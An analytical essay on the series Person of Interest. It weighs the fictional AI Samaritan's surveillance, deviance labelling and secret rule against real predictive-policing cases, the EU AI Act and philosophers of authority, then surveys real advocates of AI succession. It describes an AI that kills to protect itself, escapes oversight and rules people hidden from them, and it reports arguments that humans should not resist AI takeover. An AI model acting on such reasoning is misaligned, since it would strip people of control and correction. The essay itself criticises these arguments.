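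DNA would be a poor way to pick out deviants because it is a weak guide to behaviour. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) analysed the genes of three million people to predict how many years of schooling a person completes, and their predictor explained 12% to 16% of the differences. Samaritan already reads people's messages and follows their movements, which would reveal far more about how they behave. DNA would be more useful for choosing people who could survive a particular disease, which is disturbing because Samaritan has just made one.

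### The Great Filter

In ".exe" (14 June 2016), Greer and Travers show Finch the good Samaritan has done. Travers says they killed only a small minority. Greer says the Great Filter is coming and Samaritan is building an ark, with room for the Machine as its companion. Telltale TV's *Person of Interest Review* (2016) takes this to mean that Samaritan will save the parts of humanity it considers worthy and herd them like animals.

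The economist Robin Hanson set out the idea in a 1998 essay, *The Great Filter – Are We Almost Past It?* Nobody has seen any sign of a civilisation spreading among the stars, so he argued that at least one step between lifeless matter and such a civilisation must be extremely unlikely. If the hard step is in the past, such as the origin of life, humanity has already been lucky. If it lies ahead, something destroys nearly every civilisation that gets as far as ours.

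Hanson's argument doesn't identify or date a disaster, so it cannot support Greer's claim that the Filter is "coming". Samaritan may know of a particular danger, but the only other character to describe an apocalypse is the boy Gabriel, who is trying to win over Shaw. Greer is also trying to recruit his listener. Samaritan itself tells Finch that it wants neither to enslave nor to destroy humanity.

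The series is firmer about some of these motives than others.

| Victims | Explanation the public gets | Samaritan's motive |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance members | They were terrorists | Probably to silence witnesses as well as remove a violent group |
| Grice and Schiffmann | None shown | Stated by Greer: Control's allies would have caused trouble |
| Dominic and Elias | Investigators suspect Fusco of shooting them | Never explained |
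| People in the tunnel | A serial killer | LeRoux says only that it was necessary |
| James Ko | A flu outbreak | Mona confirms the DNA plan, but not its purpose |

Elias survives his wounds, but Samaritan's agents kill him in the final season. By then Samaritan has also killed Joseph Soriano, a law enforcement officer, by causing a heart attack through his pacemaker. Each death appears to have a different cause, so nobody investigating one has a reason to look at the others.

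### What a 99% accurate test would do

Suppose Samaritan's motives were good and it wanted only to find people who would commit serious violence. Suppose also that one American in 10,000 is such a person, and that its test is 99% accurate both ways. It catches 99% of real threats and clears 99% of everybody else. For a population of 320 million, roughly that of the United States in 2015, the results look like this:

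| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 31,680 | 320 | 32,000 |
| Everyone else | 3,199,680 | 316,768,320 | 319,968,000 |
| Total | 3,231,360 | 316,768,640 | 320,000,000 |

The test flags 101 innocent people for every real threat, so only about one flag in 100 is right. This is because there are so many innocent people that 1% of them far outnumber all the real threats. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The base rate is the share of the population that has what the test is looking for.

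For at least half the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,100. Repeating the test helps only if its mistakes are independent. A second independent test of the same quality would leave about 31,400 real threats and 32,000 innocent people flagged, and a third would leave about 31,000 threats and 320 innocent people. If all three tests used the same camera footage and phone records, many of the same innocent people would be flagged every time.

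In the previous autumn and winter, Control's operatives had "handled" 853 people after Samaritan identified them as threats. If Samaritan had picked those names at random from the 3.2 million flags, about eight would have been real threats. It presumably picked the strongest cases and did much better than that, but Control could not find out how much better.

A test result can also be right at first and become wrong later. The Machine gives Finch's team Blackwell's number early in the final season. They find that he is an ex-convict who is doing nothing wrong, and leave him alone. Samaritan then recruits him, and he shoots and kills Root.

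### What a perfect test would leave unsettled

The characters mostly treat both AIs' predictions as infallible, and in the story they nearly are. So suppose that Samaritan's test never makes a mistake, and that it flags exactly 32,000 people, all of them real threats.

The figure of 32,000 still depends on what counts as a threat. If the definition also covers people who obstruct Samaritan, and one in every 1,000 Americans does, the same perfect test flags another 320,000 people. Those flags are all correct under the broader definition, so a more accurate test would not take anyone off the list.

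In ".exe", the Machine shows Finch a simulation of how the world would be if he had never built it. Shaw, still a government assassin, shoots Henry Peck, an analyst who has discovered illegal mass surveillance. When her partner asks how she can be sure he was guilty, she answers that the intelligence is never wrong. It was right that Peck knew about the surveillance and was reporting it, which is what mattered to whoever wrote the list.

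Deviance depends on the judge's norms even more than threat does, because whether someone will set off a bomb is a matter of fact. In 1952 the first diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a "sexual deviation", and every US state treated sex between men as a crime. A test that applied those norms without error would have labelled gay people deviant. The association dropped the diagnosis in 1973, though gay people had not changed.

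Samaritan could define deviance statistically instead of relying on custom, but if deviants are the least typical 1% of people, the United States has 3.2 million of them however well everybody behaves. If Samaritan killed them all, there would be a new least typical 1%. And if it tracked 100 unrelated habits and counted anyone in the outer 1% on any of them as deviant, about 63% of the population would qualify.

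### Chicago's list of people at risk

A real police force has scored people for crimes they had not committed. In 2013 the Chicago Police Department began using its Strategic Subject List, which reporters called the "heat list". Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had developed it with federal money. The first version used records of people arrested together. It raised a person's estimated risk of being murdered if people arrested with him, or with those associates, had later been murdered. The pilot covered the 426 people with the highest estimates.

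In *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the pilot by comparing people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, so the programme had not protected them, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The evaluators suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases.

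Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year were on the list. Just 0.7% of the people listed were killed, but that was nearly 50 times the rate for Chicago as a whole, so the model had found people in unusual danger.

Later versions scored almost 400,000 people from 0 to 500. The score combined a person's risk of shooting somebody with their risk of being shot, and it rose if they had already been the victim of a shooting or an assault. Jeff Asher and Rob Arthur, writing in the New York Times in 2017, worked out the weights from data the city had released. Being young at the time of the latest arrest raised the score most, and gang membership had very little effect.

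Combining victims and offenders made sense for a public health programme, since young men in violent neighbourhoods are often both. It suited policing badly, because an officer could not tell from a high score whether he was meeting somebody who needed protection or somebody to suspect. Officers and social workers visited some people at home to warn them and offer help. One man they visited, Robert McDaniel, had no record of violence and was later shot twice. He told Matt Stroud of The Verge, for the 2021 article *Heat Listed*, that neighbours who saw the visit had taken him for an informer.

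The department retired the programme in November 2019, after its federal funding ran out. In January 2020 the city's inspector general listed its faults, including unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and too little control over who could see the information. The scores also drew on arrests that had never led to a conviction. McDaniel could learn that he was on a list, and an inspector could examine how it worked, only because the police admitted that it existed.

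### The European bans

The European Union's AI Act prohibits two practices that resemble Samaritan's, and the prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. Article 5 covers them as follows:

- **Social scoring.** Nobody may use AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the rating leads to certain kinds of bad treatment. The treatment must either take place in a setting unrelated to the one where the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.
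- **Predicting crime from a profile.** Nobody may use AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. AI may still help a human assess somebody's involvement in a crime when verifiable facts already link that person to it.

The social scoring ban allows scores that have fair consequences, such as a bank's credit rating based on a customer's debts. Samaritan's deviant label clearly falls under the ban, since it combines people's medical records, friendships and internet use and can lead to their killing. Chicago's list is a harder case under the crime prediction ban. Its scores came partly from arrests and shootings, which are recorded events rather than personality traits, but many of those events did not link the person to any particular crime.

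Both bans depend on somebody defining the offence, as Samaritan's labels do. In Europe, regulators and courts decide in public what counts as "unjustified" or "out of proportion", and the person affected can appeal.

Samaritan could fall outside the Act. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Garrison gave Samaritan a national security job. It would lose the exclusion once it started scoring ordinary citizens for other reasons, but a regulator would have trouble finding out because the office Samaritan reports to isn't allowed to look at its computer.

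## Greer's argument for obeying Samaritan, and whether it holds

Greer thinks people should obey Samaritan, and he doesn't mind that nobody can look at its computer. He explains why people should obey it in conversations from the second season to the second-to-last episode. His reasons go back to something that happened to him as a young spy.

### The traitor at MI6

In the 1973 flashbacks of "The Cold War", Greer works for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. His deputy chief, Blackwood, sends him to kill Oleg Luski, an agent of the Soviet KGB. Greer and a fellow officer, Joshua, chase Luski, who kills Joshua. Greer then shoots Luski and questions him. Luski says that he secretly works for MI6 and that Blackwood works for the KGB. Blackwood had evidently ordered the killing because Luski could expose him.

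Greer lets Luski live and goes to see Blackwood. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Greer tells Blackwood that the "invisible lines" between countries will soon disappear and that wars between nations will seem as antiquated as MI6. He then shoots Blackwood, burns his own personnel file and goes underground. The wiki suggests he has learned that "King and country" is an illusion and that anyone's loyalty is for sale.

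His distrust has some basis in history. Blackwood mentions the Cambridge Five, a real group of Cambridge graduates who spied for the Soviet Union. One of them, Kim Philby, had headed MI6's section for countering Soviet espionage.

But Greer concludes more than the evidence supports. Joshua died doing his duty, and one honest officer found the traitor in a few days. Mark points out that the show's other government killers were also betrayed by people they trusted, yet took a very different path. Reese and Shaw went to work for Finch, saving strangers one at a time. The betrayal also explains why Greer stopped looking for a human ruler, but not why he wants a machine to rule, since no such machine existed in 1973.

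### What Greer tells Stanton and Finch

In "Dead Reckoning" (31 January 2013), Greer recruits Kara Stanton, Reese's former CIA partner, and tells her the Greek story of the Olympian gods overthrowing their parents, the Titans. According to TV Tropes, he compares the superhuman intelligences that he thinks should rule humanity to the Greek gods, first with her and later with Finch.

TV Tropes contributors object that the gods of the myths are petty, vindictive and corrupt. The myth also gives no reason to obey Zeus, since it shows only that his generation was strong enough to defeat the Titans in a war and replace them. In Hesiod's version, Zeus then swallows the goddess Metis because she is fated to bear a son who would replace him. Samaritan similarly blocks other people's AI research.

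Greer gives his fullest explanation in "A House Divided" (6 May 2014), while Finch is his prisoner. Person of Interest Wiki records these claims:

- The world needs structure, and Samaritan will provide it.
- The era of the nation-state is over, and alliances are an illusion.
- Greer wants to live under a more just rule. Samaritan will provide that too, because it will decide by "pure logic".
- He has no intention of controlling Samaritan. He accuses Finch of hobbling the Machine and says he will celebrate Samaritan's brilliance instead.

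During this conversation, Greer looks out over New York in darkness and remembers the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941, which he lived through as a child. The memory is presumably real, but he is responsible for the blackout, which Vigilance caused.

Greer also misquotes *Hamlet*, telling Finch, "What a piece of work is your Machine, Harold." Hamlet says this of man, and ends the speech by saying that man gives him no pleasure. TV Tropes contributors think Greer has missed the speech's bitterness. Greer may equally have changed the line on purpose, since he shares Hamlet's low opinion of people and admires machines instead.

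By ".exe" (14 June 2016), Greer can point to results. Finch is unmoved, and Greer complains, "For a genius, you're truly obstinate in the face of evidence" (quoted in Doux Reviews). When Finch says that people will decide their own fate once his virus has done its work, Greer answers that another superintelligence will arise sooner or later.

### Samaritan's case for itself

In "The Cold War", Samaritan makes its own case through the boy Gabriel, who tells the Machine, "Human beings need structure, lest they wind up destroying themselves." Gizmodo recounts Samaritan's argument that free will is only an excuse for ideology, which leads to killing, and that people who ardently followed their religions have fought wars for thousands of years. Samaritan says people now need to believe in only one thing, which TVLine quotes as "me. For I am a god."

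Samaritan says it keeps people alive because both it and the Machine need the information people generate. That is some reassurance against extermination, but very little against anything else, because Samaritan can need people without giving them a say in how they are governed.

The Machine replies that the world belongs to people and so does their free will. It says that, unlike Samaritan, it has a moral code. Samaritan answers that it has seen that code waver, which is a good reply because the Machine had sent Finch's team to kill Congressman McCourt.

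In ".exe", shortly before Finch releases the virus, Samaritan speaks to him from a screen. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, it wants to reshape the environment so that humanity operates at its most efficient, and it eliminates those who refuse. When Finch will not back down, it tells him he cannot stop the inevitable.

Greer's aims differ slightly from Samaritan's. He wants to be rid of corrupt rulers and talks about justice, while Samaritan wants to correct everybody and talks about efficiency without saying what the efficiency is for.

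### The argument as a set of premises

The A.V. Club's review of *Person of Interest* sums up Samaritan's case as follows: artificial intelligence is more powerful than people, people are chaotic, and so artificial intelligence should take control. This version is easy to reject, because power gives nobody a right to rule. Greer's statements support a better one:

1. Human rulers are corrupt and divided.
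2. Samaritan judges better than they do and lacks the motives that corrupt them.
3. Whoever judges best should rule.
4. Therefore people should obey Samaritan.

Some real advocates of machine succession would accept a future without people, but Greer's argument is about people who go on living under a machine, so he has to give them a reason to obey it.

### "Human rulers are corrupt and divided"

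The series shows many corrupt officials, but Greer himself bribed Congressman McCourt and used Vigilance to frighten others, so he is partly responsible for the Washington he describes.

Greer could answer that honest officials would have refused him, and he would be right. He showed that one committee chairman, one senator and a few frightened advisers were enough. But the same facts support a different remedy, which is requiring more people to agree in public before anyone can hand over so much power.

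Greer treats division as a fault, but the designers of the American government relied on it. James Madison argued in *The Federalist* No. 51 (1788) that each branch of government should have the means and the motive to resist the others. He wrote that if angels governed men, a government would need no controls. Greer, who says that the Machine resembles an angel in action, thinks he has found such a ruler, but the controls are unnecessary only if he is right.

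Division between countries is harder to defend. The Blitz killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain, and no balance between branches of government could have prevented it. Greer has the stronger case here, but it only supports having some authority above nations, which could be human. People have proposed such authorities for centuries, and the European Union has helped keep peace among countries that used to fight each other. To justify obeying Samaritan in particular, Greer needs his claim that it judges better than humans do.

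### "Samaritan judges better and lacks their motives"

Samaritan is better than any official at finding people and predicting what they will do, but judging people also involves deciding what matters, and its record there is poor. According to TV Tropes, within a minute of coming online it had labeled more than 22 million people in the United States, about 7% of the population, as deviants. The grounds included "expression of aberrant beliefs", "multiple sexual partners" and "attention deficit disorder". Even if these labels were all accurate, a ruler who cared about justice would have no use for them.

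Greer's phrase "pure logic" hides this gap. Logic shows what follows from starting points but doesn't supply them. A system that valued only the number of people alive and one that valued only people's freedom could both reason perfectly and give opposite orders.

Kate Woodbury makes a different complaint in her blog post *The Theme of Person of Interest, Season 4*, where she calls Samaritan's solution simplistic. Removing the most dangerous people won't work, she argues, because people don't behave as they are told and don't stay happy when given what they supposedly want. She thinks the writers gave Samaritan a child's voice to make this point. Her argument would be stronger against a human dictator. Samaritan watches everyone all the time, so it can respond to each surprise and doesn't need people to stay the way it left them.

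Samaritan does lack some of the motives that ruined Blackwood. It can't be bribed with money, and it has no country to betray. But its own survival is one of its two standing goals. TV Tropes contributors say that Greer has replaced thousands of corrupt officials, who could each do limited harm, with a single one with no limits. "Corrupt" is the right word if it means using an office for one's own ends. The government gave Samaritan the job of finding terrorists, and Samaritan used that job to have Control's operatives kill four programmers who had worked for Samaritan.

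In the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Plato bars the guardians who rule his ideal city from owning gold, silver or private houses, because rulers with property would start to protect it against the citizens. He also wants rulers who would rather not rule. Samaritan owns companies on every continent and hides copies of itself on other people's devices, so it has more to protect than any guardian.

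In Samaritan's defence, a protector has to survive to protect anyone. Hospitals vaccinate nurses before most patients for the same reason. This justifies self-protection as long as it serves the people being protected. When the two conflict, Samaritan puts itself first, removing Control for trying to prevent what looks like a terrorist attack. The Machine faces the same choice in ".exe" and helps Finch release a virus that will destroy it, because the virus will also destroy Samaritan.

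### "Whoever judges best should rule"

If Samaritan did judge better than anyone, Plato would agree with Greer up to a point. In the *Republic*, he compares a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm. None of them has studied navigation, and they dismiss the one true navigator as a stargazer. Plato thinks letting people rule a city without knowing what is good is as absurd as letting these sailors steer.

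Michael Walzer gave a well-known answer to this kind of argument in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). Passengers trust a navigator to steer after they have decided where to go, and choosing the destination is the political decision. By this reasoning, Samaritan could run the trains in New York without having any right to decide what New Yorkers should believe. Plato would reply that choosing the right destination also takes knowledge, and Greer would agree.

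David Estlund's objection works even if Plato is right about that. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know them better than others. He denies that this knowledge gives those people a right to rule, and he calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietician may know what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to order him to eat it.

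Estlund thinks that anyone who claims power over others must be able to justify it in terms that everyone with a reasonable, or "qualified", point of view could accept. A claim to superior wisdom fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who is wise. Majorities also rule over people who disagree with them, so Estlund has to explain why their rule is justified. He argues that fair elections put nobody in a superior class and do better than chance at reaching good decisions.

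Greer has two good replies. One is that Samaritan's rule puts no citizen above another, because everybody obeys the same machine. This might be convincing if Samaritan gave everyone equal orders. In the series, however, it classifies Greer as "Primary" and numbers its assets, while it gives other people labels that can get them killed.

The other reply comes from Estlund's own book, where he describes a flight attendant who orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. The passenger has not agreed to obey, but refusing would be wrong, so Estlund thinks the attendant has authority over him anyway. If Greer is right about the Great Filter, a catastrophe he says is coming, everyone would be in the passenger's position.

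The comparison fails because the passenger can see the wreckage, while Greer never says what the catastrophe is and nobody outside Samaritan's circle has heard the warning. The attendant's authority also lasts only as long as the emergency, and it covers tending and moving the injured, not personal matters such as the passenger's religion.

### Why Raz's test suits Greer best

Greer's most useful ally is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who set out the "service conception" of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On this view, an authority exists to help its subjects do what they already have good reason to do. It has three parts:

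- An authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them.
- The normal way to show that somebody has authority over a person is to show that she would act better on her own reasons by following the orders than by deciding for herself.
- A binding order replaces her own weighing of the matter. She doesn't simply add it to the list of things to consider.

A simple example is a patient who takes a pharmacist's advice about which drugs not to mix. She wants to stay well, the pharmacist knows more than she does, and she'd do worse if she reconsidered the advice every morning.

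Raz's conditions favour Greer because they don't require elections, consent or a human authority. They also allow an authority to make mistakes and keep its standing, as long as people do better with it than without it. If Samaritan were as wise and disinterested as Greer thinks, Raz's account would justify much of what Greer wants, but Estlund's would still justify none of it.

Samaritan fails the first condition of the test because some of its orders are based on its own reasons and only appear to be based on the recipient's. It orders Control to kill Yasin Said because he knows too much. She kills to stop terrorists, and Said isn't one. Claire Mahoney, one of Samaritan's recruits, wants to find a purpose in life, and Samaritan has her shot to make her story convincing.

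Greer could still say that people come out ahead on balance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a citizen faces 1,000 decisions, 100 of which affect Samaritan's survival. On her own, she gets 70% right. Samaritan's orders are right for her 95% of the time when its survival isn't at stake, but only 20% of the time when it is. She would get 700 decisions right on her own and 875 by obeying.

| What the citizen does | Right decisions, Samaritan has no stake (of 900) | Right decisions, its survival is involved (of 100) | Total right |
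|---|---|---|---|
| Always decides for herself | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Always obeys | 855 | 20 | 875 |
| Obeys only where Samaritan has no stake | 855 | 70 | 925 |

As Greer would expect, the citizen does better by obeying Samaritan in everything than by relying only on her own judgment. But she does best by obeying it only where it has no stake. Raz's account leads to the same result, because it holds that authority varies by person and subject. For example, he says an expert pharmacologist may not have to defer to the government about the safety of drugs. On this account, Samaritan would have authority over train timetables but not over who is a terrorist.

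The citizen can follow that policy only if she can tell the two kinds of order apart, and Samaritan makes sure that she can't. The order to kill Said looked like all the others. If her only choices are to obey always or never, the totals favour obedience, but a late train and a wrongful killing each count as one mistake in those totals. Obedience means 225 fewer ordinary mistakes and 50 more in matters of Samaritan's survival. She therefore does worse by obeying if a mistake in those matters is more than four and a half times as bad as an ordinary one, as killing an innocent man surely is.

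In a 2006 article, *The Problem of Authority*, Raz stated more explicitly a further condition, that the matter must be one where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Whom to marry and what to believe obviously fail this condition, and Samaritan wants to decide what people believe.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill examined the old saying that a good despot would be the best form of government. He remarked that the despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good, much as Greer believes Samaritan to be. Mill still rejected despotism, because he thought people with no say in their own affairs would lose the ability to manage them. Some of Samaritan's assets already show signs of this. Travers tells Control to trust the system when she asks for evidence, and the federal agent Martin LeRoux says that a tunnel full of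 bodies was necessary but doesn't say what for.

### Nobody can check that Samaritan is wise

Greer might say that Control has no right to ask for proof, since people trust pharmacists without knowing much about drugs. But patients have other evidence, because regulators test the drugs, other pharmacists would notice an error, and doctors can see patients who get ill from bad advice.

Almost all the evidence in Samaritan's favour comes from Samaritan itself. Greer shows Finch its good works in its own operations centre, and it can alter the results by disguising its killings. According to TVmaze, in the Machine's simulation of a world where Samaritan has no opponent, a detective says that all kinds of cases are down except missing persons.

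Raz's discussion of mistakes helps explain why this matters. If someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the total is obviously wrong even though the error may be tiny, but a total that is off by thousands may look reasonable until someone redoes the sum. Samaritan's worst errors would be of the second kind, and nobody else has the data needed to check for them.

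Only the Machine is capable of checking Samaritan's calculation, and it reaches the opposite conclusion. Greer's principle that people ought to defer to superior intelligence doesn't tell them which of the two superintelligences to believe, and one of them thinks that the world belongs to people. People made Samaritan too, so Greer can't dismiss the Machine's opinion just because Finch trained it.

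Finch can't claim to be able to check his own creation. In "A House Divided" he tells Greer that the Machine's abilities grew in ways he hadn't expected, and that he had feared it might decide humanity was irrelevant. Because he couldn't be sure, he limited what the Machine could do. In ".exe" he applies the same reasoning to Samaritan, telling Greer that they will never know whether it has any concern for human lives, so he will never cede control. Greer removed the limits despite being just as uncertain.

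### Its rule cannot end

Plato expected his guardians to fail eventually. In Book VIII of the *Republic*, the ideal city begins to decline when its rulers miscalculate the right time to breed children and unsuitable people come to power. He also kept future rulers in training and lesser offices until they were fifty. Samaritan took command on the day it became fully conscious, and Gabriel admits its inexperience when he says, "I was young, and I had so much to learn."

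Karl Popper, who criticised Plato at length in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), thought we should ask how a society can organise itself so that bad rulers can't do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule. He thought the main virtue of democracy was that people can remove a government without bloodshed, whether or not they chose a wise one.

Even somebody who mostly agrees with Greer has a reason to refuse him. Suppose she is 90% sure that Samaritan is a good ruler. If she can dismiss it after a year, she takes a one in ten chance of a bad year, but if she can't, she takes the same chance of a bad ruler for as long as there are people. If Samaritan is good, she does nearly as well either way, so she should insist on being able to dismiss it.

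Greer's best reply is that people would dismiss Samaritan the first time it did something right but unpopular. Countries face the same problem with judges and central bankers, and they solve it by making those officials hard, but not impossible, to remove. A parliament can change the law that protects a central bank, whereas Samaritan kills or seizes people who might cut off its data, as Control learned in the Correction.

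Greer could also rely on his claim that a superintelligence will arise whatever Finch does. The Machine's simulations support this claim, because Samaritan also comes into existence in the simulated world without the Machine. The Machine ran them to persuade Finch, so they are not neutral evidence. Even if they are right, it follows only that people will have to live with some superintelligence, not that they must obey it. The series ends with a copy of the Machine still running and nobody under its orders.

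### Nobody asked the people it rules

In the last of those simulations, Garrison tells Greer that some of his colleagues think Samaritan has exceeded its mandate. Greer replies that Samaritan follows only its own mandates, and that they should concentrate on their jobs while they still have them. He then has Root, who works for him in this simulation, deal with Garrison. Person of Interest Wiki notes that Samaritan has by then made Congress irrelevant.

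Hardly anybody has agreed to be ruled by a state either. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. Greer could reasonably ask why Samaritan should need consent that states have hardly ever obtained.

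But Hume's passenger wakes up on a ship and knows who the captain is, so he can complain and organise the other passengers. Almost none of the 320 million people Samaritan watches know it exists, so they can't object to its orders, and mostly it doesn't give them any. Instead, it changes their election results, reads their messages and gives their children tablets.

Samaritan's secrecy leaves a gap in Greer's argument that none of his replies can fill. A person obeys an authority by recognising its order and acting on it. Raz noted in 2006 that an authority can function only if people can know who it is and what it requires. Greer's conclusion that people should obey Samaritan could apply to its assets and a few officials. It gives everyone else nothing to do, because Samaritan steers them without asking for their obedience. Even if they have a reason to obey a wise ruler, they may not have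 a reason to accept being steered by a hidden one.

Greer could have made his case openly by having Garrison hold hearings on Samaritan, and its ability to stop attacks would have won over many people. Instead he staged a bombing, which suggests he didn't expect his argument to persuade the people who would have to obey Samaritan.

### Whether Greer only wants control

Mark rejects Greer's stated reasons, arguing that he wants control and has no interest in a more peaceful world, and that Samaritan gives him a way to force people into his vision of order. Much of Greer's behaviour fits this. He deceives nearly everyone he works with, including Collier and Control, whose faith in a cause he exploits much as Blackwood had exploited his. He likes to be present when they find out. In "Asylum" he seems almost gleeful that a surgeon is about to cut Root's head open.

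After "A House Divided", a reader of Doux Reviews argued that Samaritan was under tighter human control than the Machine because its masters could point it at whomever they liked. This was a sensible reading at the time, but in the next episode Greer put Samaritan in command.

Greer's later conduct is hard to reconcile with a wish for personal power. In "Panopticon" he wants to kill Garrison but waits because Samaritan tells him to. He spends the fourth season helping to hunt down the Machine, and when Samaritan decides it wants the Machine as a companion, he delivers the offer to Finch without complaint. TV Tropes contributors describe him as a villain who demoted himself and is happy about it.

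Greer also dies for Samaritan, in the episode ".exe". Finch tells him that ceding control is not the answer, and Greer realises that Finch would never have trusted the Machine with the password that activates the virus. He reasons that the virus will be useless if Finch dies. Samaritan seals the two of them in a room and removes the air. According to TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 05 E 12*, when Finch warns that Samaritan will kill Greer too, Greer answers, "The queen sacrifice! So be it!" He dies telling Finch that history will revere them.

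Greer's sacrifice achieves nothing, because the Machine sends Finch the door code through his phone. The Machine later reveals that it had worked out the password itself and left the decision to him. Greer was right that Finch hadn't shared the password, but neither he nor Samaritan foresaw that the Machine could guess it. Contributors to TV Tropes add that a gunshot would have killed Finch more reliably. WhatCulture's *10 Best Person Of Interest Episodes* remarks that Greer stayed faithful while his god suffocated him, and used up his breath praising it when he might have stopped Finch from escaping.

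Greer's death rules out the simplest version of Mark's theory, since a man who wants power for himself doesn't die to preserve somebody else's. It leaves room for another version, in which Greer wants other people controlled but doesn't need to control them himself. The A.V. Club's critic comes close to this, saying that Greer has only shifted his allegiance from a human to an artificial intelligence. He was a loyal officer until his superior betrayed him, and Samaritan gave him something to be loyal to again.

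Greer's obedience would be better evidence if Samaritan had ever ordered something he thought wrong, but it never does in the episodes. Its view of people is so close to his that Mark describes it as Greer taken to extremes, and when it orders him to die, he has already concluded that Finch's death is worth his own.

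## Greer beside real people who welcome machine successors

Greer dies certain that a machine should take over from human rulers. Some real scientists and technology executives have also welcomed a machine takeover, and a few had published such views before the series began. Most of them describe future machines as humanity's heirs, however, while Greer wants a machine to govern people.

Their arguments tend to run together three claims that need separate support:

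1. AI will take over whatever people do.
2. It would be good if AI took over.
3. People should help AI take over, or obey it afterwards.

A person can hold any of these views without the others. *Handing over humanity* (Ruxandra Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who thinks rule by a superintelligence is unavoidable but would prefer something else. Another person might think machine successors would be wonderful but deny that anybody may impose them on people who object. If machine rule is inevitable, the case for helping to bring it about is weaker, because it will happen without that help.

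### Moravec, de Garis and Page

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, and he thought culture would then develop without human bodies. He suggested that people could join in by having a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer, layer by layer.

Moravec welcomed this because he saw the machines as descendants. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) quotes him calling them "ourselves in more potent form". The phrase is from Moravec's later book *Robot* (1999), where he also says people should give the machines every advantage and bow out when they can no longer contribute. In the meantime, he imagined a comfortable retirement for humanity, paid for by taxes on companies run by robots.

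Hugo de Garis, who designed artificial brains, was much gloomier. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he expected a war between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines called "artilects" (artificial intellects) even at the risk of human extinction, and "Terrans", who would kill to prevent it. He thought the war would come late this century and kill billions of people. He leaned towards the Cosmists but feared what they would bring about, and he didn't promise that artilects would treat people kindly. Because the Terrans could win, his argument doesn't make a machine takeover certain.

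According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Google co-founder Larry Page argued with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in 2015. In Tegmark's account, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people left digital minds free. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) adds that Page accused Musk of "speciesism". Musk has often told the story, but Tegmark is the better witness because Musk is a business rival of Page. None of these accounts includes Page's view of what would happen to people.

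The word "speciesism" comes from the debate about animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he argued that similar interests deserve equal weight whatever species has them. If an AI could suffer, his principle would give its suffering equal weight, but that gives nobody a reason to step aside. A government that cared equally about two peoples would not let one displace the other. Even if Page's accusation was fair, it supports treating AIs decently but does not show that they should replace humans.

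### Sutton and Faggella

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. In a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, he asked why the most intelligent beings shouldn't become powerful and said people should not resist succession. His view is close to Greer's principle that whoever judges best should rule.

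Sutton has since given the argument in four steps. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) lists them: there is no global consensus about how to run the world, people will eventually create true intelligence, that intelligence will surpass present human intelligence, and power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents.

All four steps are predictions, so they can show at most that AI will take over, not that it should. The first is less secure than it looks, because countries have held back from cloning human beings even without a common plan for the world. The last is doubtful among people, since the most intelligent rarely govern, but it is more plausible if AI is as far ahead of people in intelligence as people are of other animals.

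Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming the result. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he was open to change because he thought the present state of the world was bad. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says it should be "embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

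Sutton often compares AIs with children, whom parents guide and then let go. The comparison fits poorly with his research programme. He told Patel that today's language models only mimic people, and he wants machines that learn from their own experience. Such machines would inherit less from humanity than Moravec's phrase suggests. An AI company researcher whom Sigal Samuel met while reporting for Vox said he could accept human extinction because developers had trained AIs on human text, so the human spirit would live on. That reasoning would apply less to the machines Sutton wants.

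Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded the "effective accelerationism" movement in 2022. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, he claims that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy, a measure of disorder, and that people should help this along. Even if he is right about the physics, it doesn't follow that those futures are good, just as the natural decay of buildings doesn't mean people should stop repairing roofs.

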